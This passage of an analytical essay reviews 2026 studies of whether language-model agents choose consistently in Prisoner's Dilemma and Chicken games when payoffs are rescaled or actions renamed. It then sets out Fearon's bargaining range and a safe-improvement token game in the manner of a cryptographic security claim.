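In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models each play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma (a game with the same structure as the arms race) against themselves. The payoffs were penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, all multiplied by one of ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory, this rescaling should not change the models' choices. The table shows the lowest and highest rates of cooperation across the ten scales.

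| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Some spread would appear by chance, but when Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels at random, they almost never got a range as large as the real one. The biggest changes came with fractional penalties, where all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. This suggests that something other than the payoffs influenced their choices. Han and colleagues note that the theory predicts no change only if the penalties alone determine a model's choices. Their prompt described a criminal interrogation, which might also have affected those choices.

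Renaming the actions in a game can change a language model's behaviour more than rescaling the payoffs. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had open models play 50 rounds of the same dilemma. The three larger models cooperated 100, 100 and 89 per cent of the time when every payoff *x* was replaced by 2*x* + 1, but 52, 36 and 47 per cent of the time when the actions were also renamed from Cooperate and Defect to Circle and Square. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked inside a smaller model and found a late surge towards cooperation that appeared only when the prompt contained the original words.

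These games are an indirect test, because repetition can make cooperation worthwhile and the premise concerns games without dominated actions. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou et al., 2026) re-analyses an earlier experiment on games played only once, including Chicken. The experiment presented each game either as a meeting between chief executives or as a conversation between friends. In Chicken, GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 runs of the business version and in 99 per cent of runs of the friendly one. Two copies of GPT-4 would have crashed every time in the business version and almost never in the friendly one. The results for the Prisoner's Dilemma were nearly the same, so in the friendly version GPT-4 almost always chose a strictly dominated action, which contradicts the other behavioural assumption as well. The paper takes its rates from published charts, but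 misreading a chart could not produce a gap this large.

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones seem to follow the payoffs more closely. *GENSTRAT* (2026) matched ten models against equilibrium play in 27 solved games, and the frontier models broke even. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, chose an action at least as good as any other 99 per cent of the time. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) gave several models 12 versions of the prompt for matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. When the models could reason before answering and the payoffs favoured one action, the wording made a detectable difference in 3 of 42 comparisons, about as many as chance alone would produce.

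This is the best evidence so far for the premise, but it comes from easy cases. When the payoffs favour one action, a competent player will find it however the game is worded. In Chicken, the right choice depends on what the other player will do, which leaves more room for a story or a label to affect the decision. Presentation still affected many models in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), where adding explicit payoffs to a realistic scenario raised equilibrium play in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 14 models. The premise needs to be tested on Chicken, using current models with reasoning enabled and payoffs rescaled as in a token game.

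Some researchers doubt that invariance is a sensible requirement. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) argues that nobody can define the set of all possible prompts, and that small changes of wording may alter the experiment itself. It recommends checking whether a result is stable within one design. In its war games, having several rival powers raised the frequency of war by 5 to 30 percentage points for all four models, although the models differed greatly in how often they fought. Stability within one design suits a claim about the direction of an effect, but a safe Pareto improvement requires more because it depends on players making the same choice in both games.

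### Room for error

A cryptographer who distrusts an estimate can usually lengthen the key with little extra computation. The theorems about conflict also have safety margins, but these are small and take a lot of resources to widen.

Take Fearon's bargaining range when the two sides disagree about the odds. Let *p*_A be A's estimate of its own chance of winning and *p*_B be B's estimate of its own. A will accept any share above *p*_A − *c*_A, and B will give up any share below 1 − *p*_B + *c*_B, so a settlement exists if

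*p*_A + *p*_B − 1 < *c*_A + *c*_B.

The left side measures their combined overconfidence. With costs of 0.1 each, they can overestimate their chances by a total of just under 0.2 and still have a deal that both would accept. More destructive weapons would widen this margin, but only in proportion to the damage, and they would make any war worse.

A player who would have won 5 in Chicken gets exactly 5 in the token game from the previous section, so any chance that the opponent behaves differently there makes the player worse off. Adding 1 to every payoff instead leaves a small margin. If the opponent dares with probability *e* rather than swerving, the player gets 6 with probability 1 − *e* and −8 with probability *e*, an average of 6 − 14*e*. This is at least 5 as long as *e* is no more than 1/14, or about 7 per cent.

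The players can't increase this margin for both of them, because adding 1 each already brings their combined payoff to the maximum of 8. They could reduce *e* instead. Each developer could use the three-step procedure, showing its model only the original game of Chicken and then converting the model's answer into a token. The model then couldn't treat the two games differently, although each side would still have to verify that the other had done the same.

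### The two claims set out like a security claim

For each claim, the table lists what a cryptographer would want to know about a scheme. The experiments on wording count mainly against the safe-improvement claim, which depends on players choosing the same way in two games. The bargaining claim depends only on stable preferences between war and the possible settlements, but a model whose preferences change with the story would undermine that claim too.

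| | Bargaining claim | Safe-improvement claim (token game for Chicken) |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Each side can reject any settlement and fight. | Each player can write either token but cannot break the agreement afterwards. |
| Bad outcome | A war when both sides would have preferred some settlement | A player does worse in the token game than it would have done in Chicken. |
| Premises | Both sides are rational and recognise one true chance of winning. War is costly, the territory is divisible, and neither side is too fond of gambling. | Players never choose strictly dominated actions, and removing one changes nothing. They make matching choices in isomorphic games. They know each other's payoffs. |
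| Theorem | There is a range of settlements that both prefer to war, as wide as their combined costs of war. | Every player does at least as well as in Chicken, however they would have played it. |
| Omissions | Whether the sides find a settlement, tell the truth about their strength or keep their promises; rival powers beyond the first two | Lies about payoffs, agreements that nobody enforces, and disputes over which improvement to adopt |
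| Evidence that would refute it | For the premises, a side that prefers the gamble of war to any settlement on offer, or one that loses nothing by fighting. For the use of the theorem to explain wars, a war between sides that had no secrets, could divide the stakes and could bind themselves. | A player that chooses differently when the payoffs or labels change. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report this for GPT-4 in Chicken, and Han and colleagues report it for five newer models in a repeated dilemma. Nobody has yet published such a test of a token game. |
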